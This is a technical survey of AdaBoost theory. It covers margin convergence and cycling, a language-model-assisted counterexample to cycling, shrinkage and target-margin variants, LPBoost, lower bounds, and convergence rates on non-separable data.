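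Rudin and colleagues (2007) study the smooth margin, −ln L/‖w‖₁. A round of AdaBoost raises or preserves it exactly when Y(rₜ) is at least the current smooth margin. A round whose weak classifier has a small edge can therefore lower it, and when AdaBoost converges to a cycle with unequal edges, the smooth margin must fall infinitely often.

They also prove that if all edges lie between r and r + σ, the minimum margin ends up between Y(r) and Y(r + σ). To test this, they ran AdaBoost eight times on one artificial data set, choosing a target edge for each run in advance. Over 3,000 rounds, the margin in each run converged towards Y of that run's target edge.

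A weak learner that doesn't always return the best classifier can reduce the margin. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire show this in *On the Dynamics of Boosting* with four training examples. The classifiers h₁ to h₄ are each wrong on a different example, and h₅ is wrong on examples 1 and 2. The maximum margin is 1/2. If the weak learner always returns the best classifier, AdaBoost cycles through h₁ to h₄ with an edge of about 0.839, and Y(0.839) = 1/2. If the weak learner only has to return a classifier with an edge of at least γ, it may return h₅, h₄ and h₃ in turn, each with edge 0.618, even though h₁ has an edge of 0.81 when it returns h₅. The margin is then only 1/3.

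For such a weak learner, the guarantee Y(γ) cannot be improved. Rudin and colleagues construct data on which AdaBoost's edges stay so close to γ that its limiting margin is arbitrarily close to Y(γ). When γ is small, this margin is only slightly more than half the maximum. The construction does not apply to a weak learner that always returns the best classifier.

### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

A cycle makes the limiting margin easy to calculate, because the average is over finitely many edges. In experiments from 2004, Rudin and colleagues found cycles on almost every small random matrix they tried, and on some with hundreds of rows or columns. They also proved that, in any cycle, the examples that keep positive weight all have the same margin and the other examples have larger margins.

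On one random matrix, AdaBoost's behaviour depended on the starting coefficients. With every coefficient starting at 0.08, it settled into a three-round cycle. Starting from 0.1, it followed a fourteen-round cycle for almost 900 rounds, while the weights drifted slowly towards a point where two classifiers tied. At round 9,381 it switched to the other classifier and left the cycle. It returned to the fourteen-round cycle after more than 13,000 rounds and stayed there until the run ended at round 30,000.

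Such jumps are possible because the update is discontinuous. Two almost identical weightings can lie on opposite sides of a tie between classifiers, and AdaBoost then adds a different classifier in each case and sends the weights to different places. Weights that move irregularly for a long time might still settle into a cycle, and no finite experiment can rule this out. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the weights always converge to a cycle.

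### A data set on which the weights never cycle

AdaBoost's weights do not always settle into a cycle. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, Erik Wang constructs a data set of 2,500 examples and eight weak classifiers with a maximum margin of 1/5. AdaBoost never converges to a finite cycle on these data when it starts from equal weights, however it breaks ties.

The construction combines two small matrices, or gadgets. Gadget A has four examples and four classifiers, and gadget B is gadget A with one easier example added. Each example in the combined data set is a pair, one from each gadget, which makes 20 kinds of example. Four of the eight classifiers depend only on the first member of the pair, and the other four depend only on the second.

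Suppose the weight of each pair is the product of a weight from A and a weight from B. Adding one of A's classifiers then changes only the A weights, and adding one of B's changes only the B weights. The combined system therefore runs AdaBoost separately on the two gadgets, updating in each round only the one whose best classifier has the larger edge.

Both gadgets approach the same cycle. After an initial period, AdaBoost spends five rounds at a time on one gadget, adding that gadget's classifiers in the order 1, 3, 4, 1, 2 or 1, 4, 3, 1, 2. The two orders alternate within each gadget, so a gadget on its own would repeat every ten rounds.

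Gadget B approaches the cycle more slowly than gadget A because B has an additional example. A burst on A multiplies A's distance from the cycle by about 0.3074, and a burst on B multiplies B's distance by about 0.4515. Between bursts, the gadget farther from the cycle has the larger edge, so it receives the next burst.

This rule keeps the two distances within a bounded ratio of each other. After N_A bursts on A and N_B on B, the distances are roughly proportional to 0.3074^N_A and 0.4515^N_B. Their ratio can stay bounded only if N_A × ln(1/0.3074) and N_B × ln(1/0.4515) differ by a bounded amount. The share of bursts that go to A must therefore converge to

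ln(1/0.4515) / (ln(1/0.3074) + ln(1/0.4515)) ≈ 0.4026.

If exactly 2/5 of the bursts were on A, the pattern ABBAB could repeat forever. But two bursts on A multiply A's distance by 0.0945, while three on B multiply B's distance by 0.0920. A's distance therefore shrinks slightly less than B's with each repetition, and the difference builds up until A needs an extra burst.

A longer pattern could balance exactly if the exact share were a fraction, so Wang has to show that it is irrational. If it were rational, the ratio of the two logarithms would be too, and some positive whole-number power of A's factor would equal some positive whole-number power of B's. Both factors are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, so each has a norm, the product of all the roots of its simplest such polynomial. The norm is 1/2 for A's factor and 1 for B's. If we calculate norms in a number system containing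 both factors, every positive power of A's factor has a norm below 1 and every positive power of B's has norm 1, so the powers can't be equal.

Each burst on A moves the A weights from near one point of A's cycle to near another, and one of these weights switches between two distinct values each time. If the full weighting converged to a finite cycle, these switches would eventually follow a repeating pattern. Since the switches coincide with the bursts on A, the order of the bursts would eventually repeat too, and A's share of them would be a rational number.

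The gadgets need unequal starting weights, but AdaBoost normally starts from equal ones. Wang chooses starting weights that are all multiples of 1/2,500 and replaces each of the 20 kinds of example with a number of copies proportional to its weight. An exact calculation of the first 140 rounds shows that the weights come close enough to the cycle for the rest of the proof to apply.

The same conclusion holds for a small range of other starting weights that have the product form. The proof does not cover nearby starting weights without that form, so it does not establish how common this behaviour is.

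### The part played by language models

Language models did most of the technical work behind the construction. Over about two weeks, GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 read the attempts in fresh conversations, summarised them and suggested directions. Wang chose which suggestions to follow.

After several attempts to prove that AdaBoost always cycles had failed, Claude narrowed the problem to two options in its fifth summary: build a counterexample from two systems whose convergence rates have an irrational logarithmic ratio, or prove that such ratios are always rational, which Claude thought was probably false. Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue the counterexample, and it produced the two-gadget construction.

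GPT-5.4 Pro spent about 64 hours on 133 prompts. Wang took more than a month to check the result, longer than it took to produce, mainly because the models' write-ups had gaps and ambiguities. Computer algebra with exact fractions verifies every finite calculation in the proof. The first version needed 10³⁰ examples to start from equal weights, and later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cut this to 2,500.

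### What converges without a cycle

The margin can converge even if the weights do not. In Wang's example, every burst on either gadget approaches the same five edges, so the average of Y over the edges converges, and so does the minimum margin. The vote also converges, with about 40% of its total coefficient on A's classifiers.

Belanich and Ortiz (2015), in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*, prove a more general result. They assume that, after some round, no two weak classifiers tie for best, so the weights stay away from the points where the update jumps. Under this assumption, the average over rounds of almost any function of the example weights converges.

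The normalised margin of example i is a ratio of two such averages. The numerator is the average of αₜMᵢⱼ, where j is the classifier added in round t, and the denominator is the average of αₜ. Both αₜ and j depend only on the weights in that round, so both averages converge, and hence so does the margin. The same argument shows that each classifier's share of the vote converges. Under further conditions on the weak learner, the combined classifier and its error rate on new data also converge.

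The proof uses Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, which concerns long-run averages in dynamical systems that preserve a measure. Here the measure assigns probabilities to sets of weightings. The theorem applies to almost every starting point under that measure, so by itself it does not establish what happens from a particular start, such as equal weights.

The no-ties condition held on every real data set that Belanich and Ortiz tried. Their experiments also gave evidence against cycling, because the number of different stumps in the vote grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas a cycle would keep reusing the same few classifiers.

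Snedeker (2022), in *Optimal AdaBoost Converges*, claims that the margins and the combined classifier converge without the no-ties condition, but the proof has a gap. It shows that, for any fixed number of rounds l, the difference between the normalised margin after t rounds and after t + l rounds tends to zero as t grows. This is true of any average of bounded terms, because l more terms barely change a long average, and it does not imply convergence. For example, sin(ln t) changes less and less over intervals of a fixed length as t grows, but it keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, ever more slowly.

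The argument for the classifiers' shares of the vote has the same gap. Snedeker's paper does correctly show that the normalised margins of examples whose weights stay above some positive level all approach the same running average of Y, and so approach one another. It is still unproved whether that average always converges when ties keep occurring.

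## How can boosting be changed so that it reaches the maximum margin?

AdaBoost misses the maximum margin γ only because of its coefficients. Most modifications therefore keep its way of choosing classifiers and reweighting examples but make the coefficients smaller.

### Why smaller coefficients help

Adding α to the coefficient of a classifier with edge r multiplies the exponential loss by Z(α). The slope of ln Z(α) is minus the edge that the classifier has under the new weights. This edge starts at r and falls as α grows, at a rate of 1 minus its own square, which is never more than 1. Therefore

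ln Z(α) ≤ −rα + α²/2.

The loss L starts at m, and the smallest zᵢ is always at least −ln L. After T rounds with edges rₜ and coefficients αₜ that add up to A, this gives

minimum margin ≥ (Σₜ αₜrₜ − ½ Σₜ αₜ² − ln m)/A.

(As in the half-margin guarantee, A stands in for ‖w‖₁.) If every edge is at least γ, the minimum margin falls short of γ by at most

(ln m + ½ Σₜ αₜ²)/A.

Robert Freund and colleagues derive this bound by treating AdaBoost as mirror descent, and it holds for any sequence of coefficients. The ln m term vanishes as A grows, but the rest vanishes only if the coefficients become small. AdaBoost's coefficients never do, because each is at least ½ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)). In the three-by-three example they converge to 0.722, and the bound on the shortfall converges to 0.36. That is more than the maximum margin of 1/3, so the bound doesn't guarantee a positive margin there, even though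 AdaBoost reaches the maximum.

The simplest change is to fix the number of rounds, T, in advance and give every classifier the coefficient √(2 ln m/T), where m is the number of training examples. The margin then falls short of the maximum by at most the same amount. With 1,000 examples and 1,382 rounds, the coefficient and the bound are both about 0.1. Using the coefficient √(2 ln m/t) in round t removes the need to choose T in advance, but the bound then shrinks like (ln T)/√T instead of 1/√T.

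### Shrinkage

Shrinkage multiplies each step by a fixed factor ν of at most 1. Jerome Friedman proposed it for gradient boosting, which extends boosting to other losses, and packages such as scikit-learn include it because it worked well in practice. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved that shrinkage also leads to large margins.

The version with the cleanest guarantee uses the coefficient α = νr. With ν = 1, this is the value of α that minimises the upper bound on ln Z(α), and for small edges it is close to AdaBoost's own coefficient (0.200 against 0.203 when r = 0.2). Substituting αₜ = νrₜ into the bound on the minimum margin gives

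minimum margin ≥ (1 − ν/2) (Σₜ rₜ²)/(Σₜ rₜ) − ln m/(ν Σₜ rₜ).

Every edge is at least γ, so Σₜ rₜ² is at least γ Σₜ rₜ, and after t rounds the sum of the edges is at least tγ. Therefore

minimum margin ≥ γ(1 − ν/2) − ln m/(tνγ),

provided that t is large enough for the right-hand side not to be negative.

Reducing ν raises the margin guaranteed in the long run, γ(1 − ν/2), but makes the penalty ln m/(tνγ) shrink more slowly. With m = 1,000, γ = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, the long-run guarantee is 0.15. After 1,382 rounds the penalty is 0.05, so the guaranteed margin is 0.10.

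A margin of 0.10 is only half the maximum, and AdaBoost also guarantees that much in the limit. The modified algorithm has a guarantee of reaching it in fewer rounds, since the bound for unmodified AdaBoost guarantees it only after about 50,000 rounds if every edge is 0.2. A smaller ν guarantees a margin closer to the maximum. In general, 2 ln m/(νγ)² rounds guarantee a margin of (1 − ν)γ. With ν = 0.1, this gives a margin of 0.18 after about 34,500 rounds.

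In practice, shrinkage usually means multiplying the full line-search step by ν. For AdaBoost's coefficient, Telgarsky proves that a small enough ν brings the limiting margin as close to γ as desired, but gives no convergence rate. The results extend to the logistic loss, which behaves like the exponential loss once all the zᵢ are large. The bounds then contain large constants that allow for slow progress in the early rounds, but Telgarsky's test with the logistic loss showed no slow start.

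### Why a little shrinkage can be enough

Telgarsky tested shrinkage on the eight-by-eight matrix on which AdaBoost reaches a margin of 1/3 instead of the maximum, 3/8. Multiplying AdaBoost's coefficient by a factor ν of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 was enough to reach the maximum, and in further runs the threshold was roughly 0.92. The theory doesn't predict this, since for ν = 1/2 it guarantees a limiting margin of only about 0.29 on this matrix, less than AdaBoost achieves without shrinkage.

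Telgarsky suggested that smaller steps avoid bad cycles, and a short calculation supports this. In the bad cycle of h₁, h₃ and h₂, each classifier misclassifies one group of examples, and the weights of the three groups settle into the ratio 1 : u : u². The next classifier is always the one that misclassifies the lightest group, so its update must multiply that group's weight, relative to the others, by u³ to restore the ratio.

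Without shrinkage, the relative weight is multiplied by (1 + r)/(1 − r). This is the ratio of correctly to incorrectly classified weight, and it equals u + u². Solving u³ = u + u² gives u ≈ 1.618. With shrinkage, the factor is only (u + u²)^ν, so u is smaller and the three groups have more equal weights.

As a result, boosting can choose h₈ instead of h₃. When h₃ is due, its group has weight 1 and the group of h₂ has weight u. The classifier h₈ misclassifies half of the weight in h₃'s group and a third of the weight in h₂'s group, as well as example 8, whose weight is now negligible. It therefore has a lower weighted error than h₃ when 1/2 + u/3 < 1, which means u < 1.5. This happens when ν is below 3 ln 1.5/ln 3.75, or about 0.920, which agrees with the experiment.

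### The path that small steps follow

Small steps also have a geometric interpretation. For a budget B, let w(B) be the vector with the lowest exponential loss among those with l1 norm at most B. As B increases, w(B) traces a path that leads to a maximum-margin vote.

To see this, take a vote with margin γ and scale it up to norm B. Every zᵢ is then at least γB, so its loss is at most m exp(−γB), and the loss of w(B) is no higher. If w(B) has minimum margin θ, its loss is at least exp(−θB), the contribution of the worst example. Comparing the two gives

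θ ≥ γ − ln m/B,

so the minimum margin of w(B) tends to γ as the budget grows.

Boosting with small steps approximately follows this path. Each step adds a little to the coefficient of the classifier with the largest edge, which lowers the loss about as much as any equally small increase in the l1 norm can. *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) showed that boosting approximately, and in some cases exactly, minimises its loss under an l1 constraint. The two solutions can differ when the constrained optimum reduces a coefficient as the l1 budget grows. On this view, stopping boosting early amounts to choosing a small budget, which is a form of regularisation.

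In the three-by-three example, symmetry makes the three coefficients of w(B) equal for every B. AdaBoost's first step of 0.35 along h₁ moves far from this path, and after three rounds the minimum margin is 0.05. With α = 0.1r, the first three coefficients are almost equal (0.033, 0.035 and 0.036), and the minimum margin is already 0.30.

Tong Zhang and Bin Yu had also proved in 2005 that boosting with restricted step sizes maximises the margin. Telgarsky explains that this result was a by-product of their work on consistency, the question of whether boosting's error on new data approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. Telgarsky's analysis needs fewer conditions and adds the rates.

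### Aiming at a target margin

Another way to make the coefficients smaller is to aim for a positive margin from the start. Recall that the share of examples with margin at most ρ is no more than exp(ρA)L/m. AdaBoost's coefficient minimises this bound for ρ = 0. For any other target ρ, the best coefficient in each round is

α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The reweighting then gives the classifier just added an edge of ρ instead of 0. Since this α minimises exp(ρα)Z(α), the minimum is no larger than the value at α = r − ρ, which is at most exp(−(r − ρ)²/2) by the inequality for ln Z. Each round therefore multiplies the bound on the share by at most exp(−(r − ρ)²/2).

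If the target is γ − δ and every edge is at least γ, then 2 ln m/δ² rounds give every example a margin of at least γ − δ. But γ is usually unknown. If the target is too low, the guaranteed limit is only about halfway between ρ and γ. Rätsch and Warmuth at first searched for a good target by running the algorithm up to log₂(2/δ) times. Other methods adjust the target during a single run:

| Method | Target in each round | Rounds sufficient for a margin within δ of γ |
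|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0 | No guarantee |
| Arc-gv | Minimum margin of the current vote | Order δ^(−(3 − γ)/(1 − γ)) |
| AdaBoost* | Smallest edge so far, minus δ | 2 ln m/δ² |
| Approximate smooth-margin ascent | Smooth margin of the current vote | Order δ^(−(3 + η)), for any η > 0 |

**Arc-gv.** Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, introduced arc-gv and proved that it converges to the optimal strategy in the game between examples and classifiers, which is a maximum-margin vote. The current minimum margin is never above γ and the edge is never below it, so the coefficient can be 0 only when both equal γ. The proof gave no rate. Rudin and colleagues supplied the first one, which applies to the best vote found so far because arc-gv can lower the minimum margin from one round to the next. The exponent in the table is 3.5 for γ = 0.2 and 5 for γ = 0.5. (Arc-gv's errors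 on new data later became important evidence in the debate about margins.)

**AdaBoost\*.** Rätsch and Warmuth call this algorithm AdaBoost\*_ν, where ν is the precision, written δ here to distinguish it from shrinkage. The target of AdaBoost\* starts high and comes down, whereas arc-gv's target approaches γ from below. Because no edge is below γ, the target is never below γ − δ. It is also always at least δ below the current edge, so each round multiplies the bound on the share of examples with margin at most γ − δ by no more than exp(−δ²/2). After 2 ln m/δ² rounds, no such examples remain. AdaBoost\* thus needs no more rounds than an algorithm that knows γ in advance.

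Rätsch and Warmuth compared the methods on 100 artificial training examples with 100 features, only two of them informative. The weak classifiers were small decision trees, and δ was 0.1. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the minimum margin was 0.37 for AdaBoost, 0.53 for arc-gv and 0.58 for AdaBoost*. A weakness of AdaBoost* is that a single classifier with a small edge lowers its target for the rest of the run. The tree learner did not always find a good enough tree, so they had to raise the target again whenever it fell below the margin already achieved.

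**Smooth-margin ascent.** Rudin and colleagues instead choose each coefficient to maximise the smooth margin, −ln L/‖w‖₁, which is always slightly below the minimum margin. The smooth margin's derivative is largest for the classifier with the largest edge, which AdaBoost also chooses, so only the step size changes. The exact maximiser has no closed formula, so finding it requires a one-dimensional search. The approximate version in the table avoids the search by using the current smooth margin as its target. Both versions run ordinary AdaBoost until the smooth margin is positive, then raise it in every round.

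Both converge to γ without a precision parameter, but their guarantee is weaker. The rate in the table omits a constant that depends on the data, and the approximate version needs on the order of 1/δ³ rounds if the weak learner always returns a classifier with edge exactly γ. Both versions were much faster than this in experiments by Rudin and colleagues.

Rudin and colleagues criticise AdaBoost* for its sensitivity to δ. If δ is too large, the algorithm may stop improving before it is close enough to γ, and if δ is too small, it takes a long time. AdaBoost* was slow in their comparison, and Rätsch and Warmuth attribute this to a poor choice of δ.

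### Recomputing the whole vote

All the methods so far fix each classifier's coefficient when they add it. *A Column Generation Algorithm for Boosting* (Bennett, Demiriz and Shawe-Taylor, 2000) introduced LPBoost, which recomputes all the coefficients in every round by solving the maximum-margin linear programme using only the classifiers found so far. The dual solution is a weighting of the examples, which LPBoost passes to the weak learner. If no classifier has an edge above the current optimal margin under this weighting, then by the minimax identity the vote is optimal for the whole collection, and LPBoost stops. Otherwise it adds the classifier the weak learner found and solves the programme again.

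In the three-by-three example, LPBoost starts with h₁ and puts all the weight on example 1, which h₁ gets wrong. Suppose the weak learner then returns h₂. The best vote of h₁ and h₂ has margin 0, and the new example weights are (1/2, 1/2, 0). Under these weights h₃ has edge 1, so LPBoost adds it. The best vote is now the equal vote, with margin 1/3, and no classifier has an edge larger than 1/3 under the updated weights. LPBoost therefore finds the exact optimum with three classifiers, whereas AdaBoost only approaches it.

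If there are finitely many classifiers, LPBoost finishes after finitely many rounds, because each round before the last adds a new one. This argument gives no useful limit on the number of rounds when the number of classifiers is huge. LPBoost must also solve a linear programme in each round, but Demiriz and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Programming Boosting via Column Generation*, report that its total computation is competitive with AdaBoost's and that its votes use very few classifiers.

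The weights in this small example jump from one extreme to another. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer discourage such jumps by adding a penalty for moving the example weights away from equality, measured by relative entropy. This replaces the minimum margin with a smooth approximation,

−(1/β) ln((1/m) Σᵢ exp(−β × margin of example i)),

which exceeds the minimum margin by at most (ln m)/β. Their scheme maximises the approximation by repeatedly mixing a new classifier into the vote and scaling down the old coefficients to make room. It reaches a margin of γ − δ within 32 ln m/δ² rounds. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1 this is about 22,100 rounds, 16 times the bound for AdaBoost*. In return, the same scheme works with capped example weights, so it can also handle data that are not separable.

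### Multiplicative and additive guarantees

Shrinkage guarantees a fixed fraction of the maximum margin γ, (1 − ν)γ, while AdaBoost* guarantees a margin within a fixed distance of it, γ − δ. When δ = νγ, the two guarantees are the same, and so are the numbers of rounds, 2 ln m/(νγ)² and 2 ln m/δ². In the worked example, ν = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, which corresponds to δ = 0.1.

The difference matters because γ is unknown. A user of AdaBoost* can calculate the number of rounds in advance, but if γ is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the guaranteed margin is −0.09, which doesn't ensure that the vote classifies the training examples correctly. With ν = 0.5, shrinkage guarantees half of γ however small γ is, but the user can't tell in advance how many rounds this takes. For γ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 553,000 rounds.

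Shrinkage can also provide an additive guarantee. Setting ν = δ always works because γ is at most 1, but it takes more rounds than necessary when γ is small. Telgarsky concludes that shrinkage is best suited to multiplicative guarantees.

### How close are these rates to the best possible?

Yoav Freund proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, any boosting algorithm needs on the order of ln(1/τ)/γ² rounds to reduce its error to τ. Telgarsky applies this with τ = 1/m, the error from a single mistake on the training set. Merely classifying every example correctly can therefore take on the order of ln m/γ² rounds. Shrinkage with ν = 1/2 reaches half the maximum margin in 8 ln m/γ² rounds, so it is optimal up to a constant factor.

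This lower bound applies to algorithms that can only query the weak learner and combine its answers, without knowing what the weak classifiers look like. *Boosting Simple Learners* (2020) avoids a bound of this kind by using the fact that the weak classifiers are simple.

A result of Philip Klein and Neal Young on games gives a separate lower bound for approaching the maximum margin itself. For some data sets, every vote with T classifiers has a margin that falls short of γ by at least a constant times √(ln m/T), for T between about ln m and √m. This is true whatever algorithm finds the vote, so in this range AdaBoost* uses as few classifiers as possible, up to a constant factor.

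In 2013, Jiazhong Nie and colleagues conjectured that the bound continues to hold until T is proportional to m. Grønlund, Larsen and Mathiasen refuted this in *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019) with an algorithm called SparsiBoost, which achieves a margin within δ of γ using on the order of ln(mδ²)/δ² classifiers. For a million examples and δ = 0.01, replacing ln m with ln(mδ²) reduces the logarithm from 13.8 to 4.6. They also proved that no algorithm can do better in general for δ between about 1/√m and a constant. With m + 1 classifiers, some vote always attains γ exactly.

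SparsiBoost first runs AdaBoost* to within δ/2 of the maximum margin. It then repeatedly halves the number of classifiers and adjusts the remaining coefficients so that no example's margin changes by more than δ/2 in total. Joel Spencer's work on discrepancy, the study of how evenly a collection can be split in two, shows that such a halving is possible. The pruning makes the final vote smaller but does not reduce training time, because AdaBoost* still has to run for on the order of ln m/δ² rounds first.

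## How fast does boosting reduce its loss, and what happens when the data cannot be separated?

On separable data, AdaBoost's loss falls geometrically. Each round multiplies the exponential loss L by √(1 − r²), where r is that round's edge. Every edge is at least γ, so (2/γ²) ln(1/ε) rounds are enough to reduce L from its starting value m to εm. Here ε is the fraction of the loss that remains, not a classifier's weighted error. With γ = 0.2, reducing the loss a thousandfold takes at most 346 rounds, and reducing it a millionfold takes at most twice as many.

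If the data are not separable, γ = 0 and this bound is useless. Collins and colleagues showed that the loss still falls to its infimum, but not how quickly. According to Telgarsky, the best earlier bound for the logistic loss, from Bickel, Ritov and Zakai in 2006, was on the order of exp(1/ε²) rounds to come within ε of the infimum. For ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁴³ rounds. Telgarsky's analysis reduces the order to 1/ε by splitting the training set into a hard part and an easy part.

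### The hard core

The dual problem of Collins and colleagues allows any list q of nonnegative example weights, whatever their sum, under which every weak classifier has zero edge. Telgarsky calls such a list dual feasible. The hard core of the data set consists of the examples that have positive weight in at least one dual feasible list. The sum of dual feasible lists is also dual feasible, so a single list can put positive weight on every example in the hard core.

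Robert Schapire devised a small example in 2010 that shows how this works. It has two weak classifiers, with coefficients u and v:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | +1 | −1 | u − v |
| Example 2 | −1 | +1 | v − u |
| Example 3 | +1 | +1 | u + v |

Examples 1 and 2 could be the same object with opposite labels. Both classifiers have zero edge when q₁ − q₂ + q₃ = 0 and −q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 0. Adding the equations gives q₃ = 0, so q₁ = q₂. The hard core therefore consists of examples 1 and 2.

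If q is dual feasible, then Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ = 0 for every choice of coefficients, because the sum is a combination of edges, all of which are zero. A vote that gets one hard-core example right must therefore get another one wrong. The other examples involve no such trade-off, since Telgarsky proves that some vote has z > 0 on all of them and z = 0 on every hard-core example. In Schapire's example, u = v = 1 is such a vote.

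Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, construct this vote greedily. For each example, they look for a weight vector that classifies it correctly and gives no other example a negative z. Such a vector exists exactly when the example lies outside the hard core. The vote is the sum of all the vectors found.

The hard core depends only on the matrix M, so it is the same for every loss. (Russell Impagliazzo's hard-core sets in complexity theory are a looser relative, since they allow classifiers a small edge.)

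### Three cases

The size of the hard core determines whether the loss has a minimiser and how fast boosting approaches the infimum:

| Hard core | Minimiser | Rounds to come within ε of the infimum |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | None, and the infimum is 0 | Order ln(1/ε) |
| The whole sample | Exists | Order ln(1/ε) |
| Some examples but not all | None, and the infimum is positive | Order 1/ε |

An empty hard core means that the data are separable, since no weighting makes every edge zero.

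When the hard core is the whole sample, some q with only positive entries satisfies Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ = 0. If z is very large on one example, it must therefore be very negative on another, which would push the loss above its starting value. Boosting never increases the loss, so all the zᵢ stay within fixed limits, and the loss has a minimum within those limits. The four corners of the square, with stumps as weak classifiers, are an extreme case because every edge is zero at the start, so boosting is already at the minimum.

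In the mixed case, the infimum of the loss over all examples equals the minimum loss on the hard core alone. Some weighted vote scores zero on every hard-core example and classifies every other example correctly. Adding a multiple of this vote to coefficients that minimise the hard-core loss leaves that loss unchanged, and the loss on the other examples tends to zero as the multiple grows.

### Turning an edge into a distance

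Telgarsky derives all three rates from one inequality. For the exponential loss, let q be AdaBoost's unnormalised weights, which add up to L, and let G be the largest value of |Σᵢ qᵢMᵢⱼ| over the classifiers, so that the best edge is r = G/L. One round lowers the loss by L(1 − √(1 − r²)), which is at least Lr²/2, so

fall in the loss ≥ G²/(2L).

To use this, one has to know that G is large whenever the loss is far from its infimum. On separable data, G is at least γL. Telgarsky reads L here as a distance: it is the l1 distance from q to the zero vector, which is the only dual feasible point. In general, let D be the l1 distance from q to the nearest dual feasible point, and let κ be the smallest ratio G/D over all the q under consideration that are not themselves feasible. This κ is the generalised weak-learning rate, which Telgarsky writes as γ(A, S). On separable data it equals γ. Unlike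 γ, it is positive for every data set, provided that the region of weights under consideration has flat faces. One round therefore always gives

fall in the loss ≥ κ²D²/(2L).

What remains is to compare D with the excess E, the amount by which the loss exceeds its infimum.

When the hard core is empty, D, L and E are all equal, so each round reduces the loss by at least γ²E/2, a fixed fraction of the excess.

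**When the hard core is the whole sample**, L no longer tends to zero, but the loss is curved around its minimum. For a parabola such as x², the height above the minimum is proportional to the square of the slope. Here the weights qᵢ are the slopes of the penalties, and because all the zᵢ stay bounded, the curvature of the penalties stays above some constant c > 0. This gives E ≤ D²/(2c), so the fall is at least cκ²E/L. Since L never exceeds m, this is again at least a fixed fraction of the excess.

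In the mixed case, the distance D is the sum of a part from the hard core and a part from the other examples. On the hard core, the excess loss is at most proportional to the square of the first part. On the other examples, the loss equals the second part. The best bound on the total excess loss E that covers both is E ≤ CD for some constant C, so the fall in each round is only guaranteed to be of order E². If each round lowers E by at least kE², then 1/E rises by at least k per round, and E is at most 1/(kt) after t rounds.

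Both fast rates rely on conditions that fail in the mixed case. On separable data, the denominator L shrinks along with D² and cancels one factor of D, but a hard core keeps L above a positive constant. When a minimiser exists, the excess loss shrinks like D², but in the mixed case the loss outside the hard core shrinks only like D.

The same argument covers losses whose slope and curvature stay comparable to the loss as it approaches zero. The logistic loss is one such loss, but Telgarsky's constants for it grow like 2^m, and it is unclear whether they need to be so large.

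### Schapire's example, solved exactly

The conflict does not come from a weakness in the proof. AdaBoost is slow in Schapire's example even though G and D both equal |q₁ − q₂| + q₃, which makes κ = 1, its largest possible value.

Suppose AdaBoost starts with h₁, which has edge 1/3 under equal weights. The new weights are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and h₂ has edge 1/2. From then on, the hard-core example that the last classifier got wrong has weight 1/2, and the next classifier's edge is twice the weight of example 3. Both classifiers are right on example 3, so every update divides its weight by 1 + r. The next edge is therefore r/(1 + r), and the edges run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. (In the three-by-three example, the next edge was 1/(1 + r), which kept the edges near 0.618.)

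With edge 1/t in every round t from the second, the product of the factors √(1 − 1/t²) telescopes, and after T rounds

L = 2√(1 + 1/T).

The infimum of the loss is 2, so the excess loss after T rounds is about 1/T. Reducing the excess to 0.001 takes about 1,000 rounds, and reducing it to 0.000001 takes about a million. Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire (2011) use this calculation in *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost* to prove that, for any ε below 1/3, AdaBoost needs at least 2/(9ε) rounds on these data to bring the average loss per example within ε of its infimum.

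The coefficients can be added up in the same way:

u + v = ½ ln(T(T + 1)),

which is about ln T. After a million rounds it is only 13.8. The best move would be to raise u and v together, which helps example 3 and leaves the other two alone. But AdaBoost changes one coefficient at a time. Raising u alone also raises the loss on example 2, and the line search stops as soon as this cost outweighs the gain on example 3. That gain is proportional to exp(−(u + v)), so the steps get shorter as the coefficients grow.

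Telgarsky proves a similar lower bound for the logistic loss. Let u be the coefficient just updated by an exact line search and v the other one. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

e^u (e^u − e^v) = 2.

Since v is at most u, the difference e^(2u) − e^(2v) = (e^u − e^v)(e^u + e^v) is at most 4. Boosting updates the two coefficients alternately, so e^(2u) grows by at most 4 per round. After t rounds each coefficient is at most ½ ln(4t), so their sum is at most ln(4t). For a given sum B, the excess is lowest when the coefficients are equal, where it is ln(1 + e^(−B)). The excess after t rounds is therefore at least ln(1 + 1/(4t)), which is at least 1/(8t).

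Boosting is fast on some mixed data sets. Telgarsky notes that rotating the three points by 45 degrees leaves the optimisation problem unchanged but aligns one coordinate with the good direction. That coordinate corresponds to a classifier that abstains on examples 1 and 2 and is right on example 3. Boosting can then come arbitrarily close to the infimum in a single round by giving that classifier a large enough coefficient.

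### How large the constants can be

Mukherjee and colleagues independently proved that AdaBoost comes within ε of the infimum in C/ε rounds, where C depends only on the matrix M. They divide the examples in the same way, into a "finite-margin set" (the hard core) and a "zero-loss set" (the rest).

If the weak classifiers output only −1, 0 or +1, where 0 means abstaining, the proof gives a bound on the constant C that is doubly exponential in the number of examples, m. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that a single exponential, of order 2^(O(m ln m)), is enough if the power of 1/ε may be very slightly larger than 1. They also show that some exponential growth is unavoidable, by constructing a data set on which every coefficient but the first must exceed the sum of all the later ones, so the coefficients double from one classifier to the next. The data include a contradictory pair like Schapire's,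 which limits each AdaBoost step to 2 ln m, so reaching these coefficients takes at least 138 million rounds with 30 examples and ε = 0.01.

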